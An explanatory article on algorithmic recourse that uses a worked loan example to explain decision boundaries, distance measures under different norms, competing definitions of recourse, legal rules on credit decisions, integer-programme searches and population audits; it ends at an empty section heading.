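# Algorithmic recourse: distance to the decision boundary as a measure of the effort needed to reverse an automated decision

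## Classifiers, decision boundaries and a refused loan

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an automated system's unfavourable decision by changing facts about themselves that they can act on. An applicant whom a bank's model refuses a loan has recourse if they can get the loan by paying off a credit card and applying again. Someone whom a model refuses purely because of their birthplace has none. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) also uses the term for the whole class of research problems about what a person should change to improve their outcome. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 50 technical papers, the earliest from 2014.

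To compare models, or people under one model, researchers need to measure how hard recourse is. They often represent a person's record as a point and the model's rule as a boundary, a line or surface that separates accepted points from refused ones. They then measure the distance from the point to the boundary, assuming that a shorter distance makes the decision easier to reverse.

Most examples in this literature involve loans, and financial firms do use AI in lending. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), credit risk modelling, at 54%, was the second most common use of AI in risk and compliance, after fraud detection.

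### From a record to a decision

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case, called features, and returns a guess about something unknown. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fair machine learning, gives the example of a lender that uses characteristics such as income and credit history to guess whether an applicant will repay. A learning algorithm works out the rule from past cases whose outcome the lender knows. The rule usually combines a formula that turns the features into a single number, the score, with a threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no.

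Take an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, both in thousands of dollars. The lender's model has only these two features, and its formula is

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0

The lender accepts anyone whose score is 0 or above. This applicant's income adds 1.5, the debt takes away 1.0, and the constant at the end takes away another 1.0. The score is −0.5, so the lender refuses the loan.

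The figures 0.05 and −0.10 are weights. Increasing a feature raises the applicant's score if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. One standard way to obtain the weights is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain step by step in *Speech and Language Processing*. Training produces one weight for each feature and one constant. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If the loan formula came from a logistic regression trained to predict repayment, a score of −0.5 would correspond to a repayment probability of about 0.38, and a score of 0 to exactly 0.5. Accepting applicants who score 0 or more would therefore mean accepting everyone whose predicted probability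 of repayment is at least 0.5.

A stricter threshold makes sense if a bad loan costs the lender much more than a missed good one. Suppose the lender wants a probability of 0.8. The score would then have to reach about 1.39. Paying off debt would not be enough, because clearing all $10,000 would raise the score only to 0.5. With the debt unchanged, the applicant's income would have to rise to nearly $68,000. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) lists the choice of threshold among the ordinary modelling decisions that can leave some people with recourse and others without it.

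### The boundary and the ways to reach it

On a graph with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, every possible applicant is a point, and the refused applicant is at (30, 10). The score is exactly 0 for a person with no debt and an income of 20, a debt of 5 and an income of 30, or a debt of 10 and an income of 40. These points lie on a straight line because each extra thousand of debt requires two extra thousand of income. That line is the decision boundary, the set of points at which the score equals the threshold. The lender accepts applicants on the line or to its right and refuses those to its left.

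The applicant is half a point short. An extra thousand of income is worth 0.05 and a thousand less debt is worth 0.10, so there are plenty of ways to make up the difference:

- Raise income by 10, to 40, and leave the debt alone (10 × 0.05 = 0.5).
- Pay off 5 of the debt and leave income alone (5 × 0.10 = 0.5).
- Raise income by 4 and pay off 3 (0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5).
- Raise income by 2 and pay off 4 (0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5).

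The list is endless because every point on the line is a possible destination. Some are odd. The applicant could borrow another 5 and still reach the boundary if income rose to 50, or income could fall to 20 if the whole debt disappeared.

Models trained on real records leave people with the same kind of choice. Ustun and his co-authors fitted logistic regressions to data on 30,000 credit-card customers. For one person whom the most accurate model refused, they found five ways to be accepted, each using a different combination of features. Raising the most recent payment from $0 to $790 would be enough by itself. So would having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. A payment of $515 would be enough if the person also had two zero-balance months.

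### Three ways to measure a change

There are many routes to the boundary, so finding the shortest requires a way to measure length. When only one feature changes, the length is the size of that change, so paying off 5 has length 5. When two or more features change together, a rule called a norm combines their changes into one number. Three norms are used most often in this field.

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction. Raising income by 4 and cutting debt by 3 has an L1 length of 7. The norm is also called Manhattan distance, because a walker on a street grid has to cover the blocks east and the blocks north separately.

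The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. By Pythagoras, the same change has a length of √(4² + 3²) = 5.

The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change and ignores the rest, which gives 4.

All the changes in the table bring the applicant's score to exactly 0. Lengths are in thousands of dollars.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income up 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
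| Debt down 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Income up 4, debt down 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Income up 2, debt down 4 | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Income up 3, debt down 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.61 | 3.5 |

The shortest row is different under each norm. Under L1, it is the one that puts the whole change into the debt, where each thousand counts double. Under L2, it is the one with 4 paid off and 2 more earned. Under L-infinity, it is the last row, where the two changes are nearly equal, because a second change adds nothing to the distance as long as it is smaller than the first. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point that the model would accept, so it depends on the norm.

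According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a systematic review, researchers have explored the L1 norm more than any other. The review also covers L0, which counts how many features change and is not strictly a norm.

Income and debt are both in dollars, so changes in them can at least be added. Most records mix different kinds of features. A loan file may hold an income, an age and a level of education, and a change of 1 means something different in each. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) divides each numerical change by the range of the feature, so that every change lies between 0 and 1 before a norm combines them. A change of category, such as from one occupation to another, counts as 1.

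### Linear and non-linear models

The loan formula is a linear model because its score is a weighted sum of the features. An extra thousand dollars of debt changes the score by 0.10 whatever the applicant's income or existing debt, which is why the boundary is straight. With three features the boundary would be a plane, and with more it would be a hyperplane. Logistic regression also has a flat boundary, because the sigmoid that turns scores into probabilities keeps applicants in the same order.

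Every other model is non-linear, and some are very simple. The body mass index, which *Classification* uses as an example of a score, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. With a threshold of 30, the boundary is at about 77 kg for a person 1.60 m tall and about 108 kg for a person 1.90 m tall, and it curves gently in between.

A decision tree is instead a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, and each path through the questions ends in a decision. The lender might replace its formula with this tree: if income is at least 35, accept when debt is no more than 12; if income is below 35, accept only when debt is under 4. The applicant at (30, 10) still gets a refusal. A raise of 4 would not change the decision, but a raise of 5 would. Paying off 5 of the debt, which was enough under the old formula, no longer is. The boundary is now a staircase of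 horizontal and vertical segments.

Lenders rarely use a single tree. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. *Sparse tree-based initialization for neural networks* (2022) distinguishes two main ways of building one: in parallel, as in a random forest, or one after another, as in gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Each tree cuts the graph into its own set of boxes. Overlaying these boxes produces a score that rises and falls in many small steps, and the boundary can turn corners wherever any tree has a cut. It can even enclose small areas of acceptance surrounded by refusals.

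A neural network produces a non-linear boundary in another way. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In the small network that Karimi, Barthe and their co-authors work through, the non-linearity comes from the hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that computes "debt minus 8", with debt in thousands of dollars, outputs 2 for the applicant and 0 for anyone who owes less than $8,000. A model that used debt only through this unit would penalise only debt above $8,000, so its boundary would have a kink at that level. A network with thousands of such units can have many kinks, and other types of unit give smooth curves.

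Different types of model can produce different decision boundaries from the same data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) plots the boundaries of a random forest and a neural network, both with default settings, on the two most important features of an electricity dataset. The forest learned irregular patterns along the date axis that the network missed. A network could sometimes learn such patterns with better settings, but those settings were hard to find.

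Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) report in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that linear and logistic models remain important references for regulators and the industry, while gradient boosting has often been the strongest machine-learning benchmark. They compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and the latest tabular foundation models, notably TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, gave the best results on average. These are large models, pretrained mostly on synthetic tables, that take in a lender's past cases together with the new ones and predict without further training. Their decision boundaries can't be written in one line, as the loan formula's can, so an account of recourse that worked only for straight boundaries would leave out the most accurate models in the comparison.

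### A short way and an easy way

Suppose a second person applies under the original formula, with the same debt of 10 but an income of 38. Their score is −0.1, so a raise of 2 or a repayment of 1 would be enough, while the first applicant needs a raise of 10 or a repayment of 5. The second applicant seems to have the easier task, and it seems natural to use the distance to the decision boundary as a measure of effort, meaning the time, money and hardship the change requires.

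In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people the smallest change that would have altered a decision, for example that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Ustun, Spangher and Liu, in work first presented in 2018, focused on changes that a person can actually make and how difficult those changes are. In *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups* (2019), Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues defined a person's recourse as the distance from their point to the closest point that the classifier accepts, and treated that distance as "the effort involved" in getting there.

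## What it means to have recourse

Wachter and colleagues, Ustun and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues all start with a person whom a model refused but would accept if their record were different. But their aims differ, and a person can have recourse under one group's definition but not another's.

### Three definitions

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation rather than recourse. It is a statement that the model returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and all the others had stayed the same. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest such change and so describes the "closest possible world" with a different outcome. That phrase comes from the philosophy of what-if statements. On the best-known account, "if Anna had left earlier, she would have caught the train" is true if she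 catches it in the worlds where she leaves earlier and as little else as possible is different.

The nearest counterfactual can be useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that scores law students using their grade average, race and result on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. One student had an LSAT result of 28 and a predicted score below the average. The nearest counterfactual that would have raised the prediction to the average was an LSAT result of 33.5 and being white. This works as an explanation because it exposes the model's dependence on race, but the student can act only on the LSAT result. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and they recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen with some regard for what those people can change.

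Ustun and colleagues build that concern into the definition, by counting only changes that the person can make. They write it as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x) such that f(x + a) = +1

Here x is the person's record, a is a set of changes to it, f is the model and +1 means acceptance. The action set A(x) contains the changes that this person could make. It excludes changes to features that cannot change and limits some others to one direction. For example, a person can gain a PhD but not lose one. Making no change must have zero cost, and a larger change must never cost less than a smaller one. The cost of recourse is the lowest cost of any a in A(x) that leads to acceptance. If no such a exists, the cost is infinite and the person has no recourse.

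For the law student, the action set would contain a better LSAT result but not a different race. The counterfactual does not show whether a better result would be enough by itself. Ustun and colleagues make a similar criticism of Wachter's method, that a search which returns an impossible change may have missed a possible one. They instead use an integer programme, a type of optimisation that can prove when no possible change exists.

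Having recourse in this sense can still be of little practical use. Ustun and colleagues warn, for example, about a model that accepts some people only if they raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Those people have recourse if the action set puts no ceiling on income. If no feature has a limit, a linear model gives everyone recourse as long as it uses at least one feature that people can act on. The effort required therefore matters, as well as whether recourse exists.

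Someone also has to decide which changes belong in the action set. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, question some of the features that Ustun and colleagues treat as actionable. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account. An American with a large student loan at a high interest rate may never be able to pay it down, and bankruptcy rarely cancels student debt. If the action set includes these changes, such people will appear to have recourse they don't have. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have panels of affected people and experts make the choice, rather than programmers.

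Gupta and colleagues drop the action set altogether and keep only the distance to the closest accepted point:

r(x) = the minimum of d(x, x′) over all points x′ that the classifier accepts

where d is a distance. They say openly that they borrow the idea from Ustun and colleagues without the permissible actions, because they want to compare groups and not to advise individuals. They do allow for some features being harder to change than others, by giving each feature its own scaling factor. A very large factor would make a feature almost immovable, but the factors are the same for everybody.

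An applicant can be close to the decision boundary and still be unable to reverse the decision. Ustun and colleagues, for another purpose, use the example of a model that looks at ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant and accepts only people with ten yeses. (The details that follow are invented.) One of the facts is that the applicant has never gone bankrupt. If each changed fact counts as 1, someone with nine yeses and an old bankruptcy is at a distance of 1 from acceptance, the smallest possible for a refused applicant, but can do nothing about the bankruptcy. Another applicant has seven yeses and lacks a savings account, a retirement account and a phone contract in their own name. This applicant's distance is 3, but a few afternoons of paperwork might be enough to get accepted. The bankrupt applicant has the better recourse by Gupta's definition but no recourse by Ustun's.

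This can happen even if the lender built the model carefully. Under the probabilities that Ustun and colleagues assume in their version, requiring every answer to be yes is the most accurate rule available.

The result is a particular problem for Gupta and colleagues, who argue for recourse because a decision based on things we cannot realistically change takes away our agency. Their distance measure does not distinguish such a decision from one that a person could easily reverse. This may be tolerable in an average over thousands of people if those who cannot reverse their decisions are few or evenly spread. For one person it is a serious error, and the rest of the case for using distance depends on how often it occurs.

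### Reasons, appeals and gaming

Knowing why a model refused someone is different from knowing what would change its decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace the difference to two ideas of what respect for a person involves. One is that people deserve to know which factors dominated the decision, even if they can't change them. The other is that people need to know how their choices affect the outcome. An applicant who lost most of their points for something they can't change may still be able to get the loan by paying off a credit card. If the lender mentions only the card, the advice is usable but misleads the applicant about why they were refused. They may come to believe that the refusal was within their control and miss grounds for a discrimination complaint.

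A counterfactual can also fall short as advice. Wachter and colleagues had presented explanations as a way to help people act, but *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations in their raw form do not seem to do that. They describe a different record, and the person still has to work out how to bring it about.

An appeal is the remedy when the record is wrong. The applicant from the loan formula has an income of 30 and a recorded debt of 10. If the debt is really 4, the correct score is 0.1 and the lender should have approved the loan. The applicant needs the record corrected and doesn't have to pay off any debt. The distance from (30, 10) to the boundary is irrelevant because that point is based on the wrong debt.

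Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" broadly enough to include appeals. They call changing one's real circumstances "recourse narrowly conceived", which is the sense that matters for distance. They suggest that refusal letters should cover both kinds. The letter would list the changes that would lead to acceptance, name a contact for anyone who already meets those conditions, and give everyone else a deadline for making the changes. A counterfactual also helps with appeals. Wachter and colleagues observe that without one, someone who suspects an error might have to check tens of thousands of items, not knowing which ones influenced the decision.

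The person who acts may also be someone other than the person the system refused. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on a morphine drip whose insurer won't pay for a treatment it has classed as "non-routine". Any useful remedy has to be open to the patient's family. A feature vector and an action set describe one individual, so they can easily leave out this kind of help.

Gaming is harder to separate from recourse. If software that scores video interviews rewards smiling, an applicant can smile on purpose. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also mention a real screening tool that favoured applicants named Jared, which someone could exploit by changing their name. In both cases the applicant changes a feature and gets accepted, as in recourse. It counts as gaming because the feature has nothing to do with being good at the job. But this depends on which features *ought*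 to count, which people disagree about. An African-American applicant who changes their name so that employers take their CV seriously is manipulating the process in the same technical sense, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think this may well be justified.

According to Barocas and colleagues, gaming arises because very different actions can produce the same change in a feature. An applicant may find an action other than the one the lender imagined. The distance is the same for both actions, even when the applicant's action flips the prediction without any real improvement.

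### Why people might be owed recourse

The fullest argument for recourse comes from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, a computer scientist and a philosopher. People make plans over years in which each step depends on the last: a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, the job to support a family. Refusing the loan disrupts the whole plan. If people can't expect to get past such obstacles, they have little reason to make long-term plans.

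Recourse matters most to people with no reserves, because a single administrative decision can do them a lot of damage if they cannot reverse it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve report on 2015, in which 46% of American adults could not have covered a $400 emergency without selling something or borrowing. They also cite a New Jersey study of people who had lost their driving licences, often for reasons unrelated to driving safety. Of these people, 42% reported losing their jobs as well, and 45% of those who lost their jobs could not find another.

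They argue that recourse is what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good. Friendship is valuable in large part because a friend would still favour you if circumstances changed. Having recourse likewise means being in a position to reverse bad decisions if they come, not just reversing one decision. On this view, even people whom the bank accepts benefit from recourse, because they can plan without fear that a single refusal will be final.

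A parallel argument about dignity draws on Kant rather than Pettit. If dignity rests on the capacity to set one's own goals and direct one's own life, people need to understand the rules that constrain them. Telling them what would produce a different result is one way to give them that understanding. *From Explanation to Recommendation* instead takes its standards from the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be.

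If any of these arguments is right, a short distance is only part of what people are owed. A person who is $1,000 short cannot plan around the gap if they never learn of it or have no way of raising the money.

### The burden on the person refused

Recourse puts the work on the person who was turned down, an objection that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise against their own position. The people who most often need recourse are probably those with the least time, money, energy and useful contacts to pursue it. Giving them a list of changes may also imply that they have only themselves to blame if they don't make those changes. And it may distract from the more basic problem that a single refusal could be disastrous for so many people.

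They reply first that a society can reduce insecurity and also give people ways to recover from bad decisions. Their second reply, which they treat as the deeper one, is that recourse already exists and is very unevenly distributed. Rich people pay lawyers to get rid of parking tickets, and powerful people use back channels to get their sons into prestigious universities. Spelling out what would reverse a decision would extend to everyone else something the well-connected already have.

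That answers the objection about distraction better than the one about burden. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano address the second by proposing a limit on how onerous a recommended change can be. Their example is a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could be accepted only after risky surgery. When even the least onerous change exceeds the limit, the system would still show it to the person, but would label it as probably too onerous and not recommend it. An auditor could then count how often this happens. A high count would indicate a problem with the system or society rather than with the applicants.

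The objection is strongest when the model is wrong. Some of the people a lender refuses would have repaid. They are already good borrowers with accurate records, so they have nothing to appeal or improve. Asking them to pay off $5,000 puts the burden of the lender's mistake on them. Gupta and colleagues touch on this when they reject the complaint that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, since the complaint assumes the standard was correct to begin with. Measuring recourse before a lender deploys a model, as Ustun and colleagues recommend, at least puts the first duty on the lender, but it doesn't identify which refusals were mistakes.

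### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people who are refused credit to specific reasons, which lenders give in an adverse action notice. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, the notice must contain the actual principal reasons, and in practice lenders list no more than four. A sample form offers phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

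The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons, and neither uses the decision boundary. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed. Suppose those people have an average income of 36 and an average debt of 8, which gives a score of 0 under the loan formula. Their income adds 1.8 points and the refused applicant's adds 1.5, a shortfall of 0.3. Their debt subtracts 0.8 points and the applicant's subtracts 1.0, a shortfall of 0.2. Income is therefore the main reason for the refusal. Yet the applicant could get the loan either by paying off 5 of debt or by increasing income by 10. A notice that gave only the main reason would be accurate but would lead the applicant toward the larger change.

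Ustun and colleagues suggest that lenders add a "flipset" to the denial notice. A flipset lists changes that would each be enough for approval, such as going from five credit cards to three. US law requires lenders to give reasons for a denial, but not to tell applicants what changes would get them approved.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards give the person a right to appeal, but they do not require the organisation to explain the decision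 or say what the person could change to reverse it.

Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this narrowly, as a right to a general overview of the system, not an explanation of one's own case. The EU Court of Justice took a broader view on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

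The Court also said that a national court could accept an explanation as sufficient if it told the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something close to this, but the Court did not make it compulsory. Nor did it require the variation to be the smallest one or something the person could bring about, so a statement about the applicant's age might do as well as one about their debt. The Court saw the explanation mainly as a means of contesting the decision. Article 15 therefore requires reasons, and showing the person a path to acceptance is at most one way of giving them.

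*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even when a human has the final say. The organisation has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's federation. Article 86, like Article 15, requires the organisation to give reasons, but it does not require the organisation to say what would lead to acceptance.

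The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113* of the Act, which lists no exception for Article 86. But the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as their start date. The right is formally in force but the classification it depends on is not, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

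## Distance to a straight boundary

The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 has a score of −0.5 and needs a score of 0. In a linear model, the smallest change that would raise the score to 0 can be found with a few lines of algebra, but the problem is harder when the change must be one the applicant can make.

### The formula

The weights are w = (0.05, −0.10), the record is x = (30, 10) and the constant is b = −1.0. The score is w·x + b, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Changing the record by a raises the score by w·a. Among all changes with the same straight-line length, the one in the direction of w raises the score most. Here that means cutting debt by two for every one added to income. On the graph, this direction is at a right angle to the boundary.

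The nearest point is therefore x + t·w for some number t, and t has to bring the score to exactly zero. *MANO* (2024), a paper on estimating classifiers' accuracy, includes the short derivation:

w·(x + t·w) + b = 0, so t = −(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²

The symbol ‖w‖ stands for the L2 length of w. Its square is 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, so t is 0.5 / 0.0125 = 40. The change is 40 × (0.05, −0.10), or 2 more income and 4 less debt, and the nearest point is (32, 6). The length of the change is t times ‖w‖:

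distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ = 0.5 / 0.1118 = 4.47

Dividing by ‖w‖ matters because the size of a score is arbitrary. If the lender multiplied both weights and the constant by 10, the applicant's score would be −5, but the boundary and the applicant's distance from it would not change.

The appendix to Ustun and colleagues' paper uses a version of the formula that divides by ‖w‖² instead. For this applicant it gives 40, which is the multiplier t, not the distance. Their upper bound on the average cost of recourse uses the same version, so it has the same problem.

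### Which norm goes with which

With other norms, the numerator stays the same, but the denominator becomes a different norm of w, called the dual norm. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, uses an explicit formula for the nearest point on a plane under any norm. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove the distance formula for every Lp norm from L1 to L-infinity. They imagine a ball around the person's point that grows until it touches the boundary. In two dimensions, the ball is a diamond under L1, a circle under L2 and a square under L-infinity.

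| Norm of the change | Norm of w to divide by | Distance | Nearest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | L-infinity: 0.10 | 5 | Debt down 5 |
| L2 | L2: 0.1118 | 4.47 | Income up 2, debt down 4 |
| L-infinity | L1: 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 3.33 | Income up 3.33, debt down 3.33 |

L1 distance is paired with the L-infinity norm of the weights because the smallest L1 change that reaches the boundary is made entirely in the feature with the largest weight. Under L-infinity, the smallest change moves every feature equally far, so all the weights contribute. In a model with 16 features, the L1 solution would usually change one feature and the L-infinity solution would change all 16.

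The norm affects the advice but not the ranking of applicants, as long as everyone can change every feature without limit. The applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 10 is 0.1 short, and their distances under the three norms are 1, 0.89 and 0.67. Each is a fifth of the first applicant's distance under the same norm, because the first applicant's shortfall is five times as large. Under these conditions, distance ranks people the same way the score does, so a lender that already has the scores learns nothing new from it about who has the harder task.

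The formula can also allow for some features being harder to change than others. If a thousand of debt is twice as hard to change as a thousand of income, dividing each weight by its difficulty factor gives (0.05, −0.05), which has an L2 length of 0.0707. The distance becomes 7.07, and the easiest change is to raise income by 5 thousand and cut debt by 2.5 thousand. Gupta and colleagues print a different formula, which multiplies the record by the factors but keeps the original weights. This changes the applicant's score from −0.5 to −1.5 and gives a distance of 13.4, when the easiest change has a length of only 7.07.

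### When only some features can change

If the applicant can change only their income, it has to rise by 10, because 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. In general, the distance is the shortfall divided by ‖w_A‖ instead of ‖w‖, where w_A contains only the weights of the features that the person can change. This rule comes from *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026), which studies candidates competing for selection. If those weights are small, even a slight shortfall requires a large change. The paper defines effort as half the squared distance, so a person who is twice as far short needs four times the effort.

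When people differ in which features they can change, a lower score doesn't always mean a greater distance. Someone with a score of −0.3 who can change only their income needs a raise of 6. The original applicant has a lower score but can change both features, so their distance is only 4.47.

Limits on the size of a change can also be handled easily with two features. If the applicant's savings cover only 3 of the debt, repayment adds 0.3 to the score and the remaining 0.2 has to come from a raise of 4. But many features, such as the number of credit cards or degrees a person has, change only in whole steps. Rounding the formula's answer to the nearest permitted values may leave the person short of the boundary, or get them across it with more effort than necessary. Finding the permitted change that takes the least effort therefore requires a search.

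### The integer programme

Ustun and colleagues do this search with their integer programme, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For the loan applicant, it works like this:

1. List the permitted changes to each feature. Suppose income can rise by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and debt can fall by any whole number from 0 to 10. That gives a grid of 66 combinations. A feature that cannot change gets no entries.
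2. Give every entry a switch that is either 0 or 1, and require exactly one switch per feature to be on. "No change" has its own switch.
3. Require the decision to flip. The weights times the chosen changes must add up to at least 0.5, the applicant's shortfall. Of the 66 combinations, 51 pass.
4. Give every entry a cost in advance, and minimise the total cost of the entries whose switches are on. If each thousand dollars costs 1, the answer is to pay off 5 of the debt, at a cost of 5. This is the same as the L1 answer from the formula.

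A person could check 66 combinations by hand, but real records have far too many. In the data on 30,000 credit-card customers, eight features can change, and each has between 4 and 3,420 permitted values, which gives about 49 quadrillion combinations. A solver can discard large batches at once, for example when even the best combination in a batch would not reverse the decision. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the change that required the least effort, or to prove that no change would work.

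A grid only approximates features such as income, which can take almost any value, but it lets the costs follow any pattern, because the lender calculates them before the search starts. Ustun and colleagues also give a version without a grid for such features, but it requires the cost to be proportional to the change. If cost is straight-line distance, grid steps of 2 for income and 1 for debt can add at most √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 to the true minimum cost, and halving the steps halves that limit.

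The grid doesn't affect whether recourse exists, as long as it includes the largest and smallest permitted change to each feature. Because the score is a sum, a person reaches their highest possible score by making the most helpful permitted change to every feature. An applicant who can raise their income by at most 2 and pay off at most 3 can gain at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. This is less than the 0.5 needed, so the applicant has no recourse, and there is no need to check other combinations. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) describes this method alongside newer ones.

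The simple sum works only if the features can change independently. Ustun and colleagues' programme can include some links between features, such as a rule that only one feature in a group may change, but leaving out a link can make impossible advice look valid. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) tested the method with constraints on single features only, because these were the ones it could enforce. They compared its answers with a complete list of the records each person could reach under indisputable constraints, such as the rule that a person whose account history grows by two years also ages two years.

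On a dataset of home-equity borrowers from the credit-scoring company FICO, 22.2% of the people whom a logistic regression refused had no recourse. The Ustun method recommended an impossible change to 41.1% of refused people and found no change for 14.1%, so nearly half of the advice it produced was impossible to follow. With only whole-number and direction limits, about 99% of people seemed to have recourse. The solver correctly solved each problem it was given, but for many people the action set contained changes they couldn't make.

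### Flipsets

The change calculated to take the least effort may not suit the person, for reasons the lender cannot see. Ustun and colleagues therefore include several options in a flipset. To build one, they solve the programme, record the answer, and add a constraint that rules out changing the same combination of features. They repeat this until they have enough options or no solution remains.

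For the loan applicant, the first option is to pay off 5. Once changes to debt alone are ruled out, the second option is to pay off 4 and earn 2 more, for a total effort of 6. The third is to earn 10 more, for an effort of 10, which completes the flipset because no combination of features remains. Each option takes the least effort for its combination, so the flipset leaves out paying off 3 and earning 4 more, which changes the same two features as the second option but takes an effort of 7.

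An option in a flipset guarantees acceptance only if the other features stay the same. Someone might pay off a debt with money from a savings account whose balance the model also uses, and still be refused. Ustun and colleagues suggest telling people which other features must not change, or recommending somewhat more than the minimum change as a buffer.

### Guarantees for a whole population

It is sometimes possible to tell whether a linear model gives everyone recourse without solving anything. Ustun and colleagues give three conditions, all for models that accept some people and refuse others:

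- If people can change every feature to any value, everyone has recourse. A refused person can copy the record of anyone the model accepts.
- If no feature has a limit, one feature that people can act on is enough, as mentioned earlier, because they can keep changing it until it makes up the shortfall.
- If every feature has a limit and at least one cannot change, the model may deny some people recourse.

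The lender that requires ten yeses is an example of the third case, because an applicant with an old bankruptcy can never reach ten. A model that meets the condition may deny recourse, but not every such model does. If the lender required nine yeses, the same applicant could still get the loan.

The answer can therefore depend on where an auditor sets the limits. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits for features such as income, so that an audit does not report a lack of recourse only because the auditor set a limit too low. Recourse that requires drastic changes will then appear in the audit as requiring very high effort.

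An audit that tests people one at a time can miss some who have no recourse. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) search a linear model for ranges of records in which nobody has recourse. Their method uses Farkas' lemma, by which any set of linear inequalities with no solution can be weighted and added to produce a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. That contradiction proves that recourse is impossible for everyone in the range, including people who are not in the lender's data.

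Lawless and colleagues divided borrowers in the FICO data into 155 subgroups by characteristics that cannot change. A check of the people in the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the subgroups, but the researchers could prove this for only 54.2%. In another 37.4% of the subgroups, the check had missed possible applicants with no recourse.

Another audit examined a points system for sentencing in Pennsylvania, which uses 37 features, including age and gender, to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. A score below 5 counts as low-risk. The audit held age and gender fixed and let everything else change, even criminal history. It still found two groups that could never get a low-risk score, one of which was men aged 21 to 25. The audit needed only the published scoring rules, not data about offenders.

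### Two credit experiments

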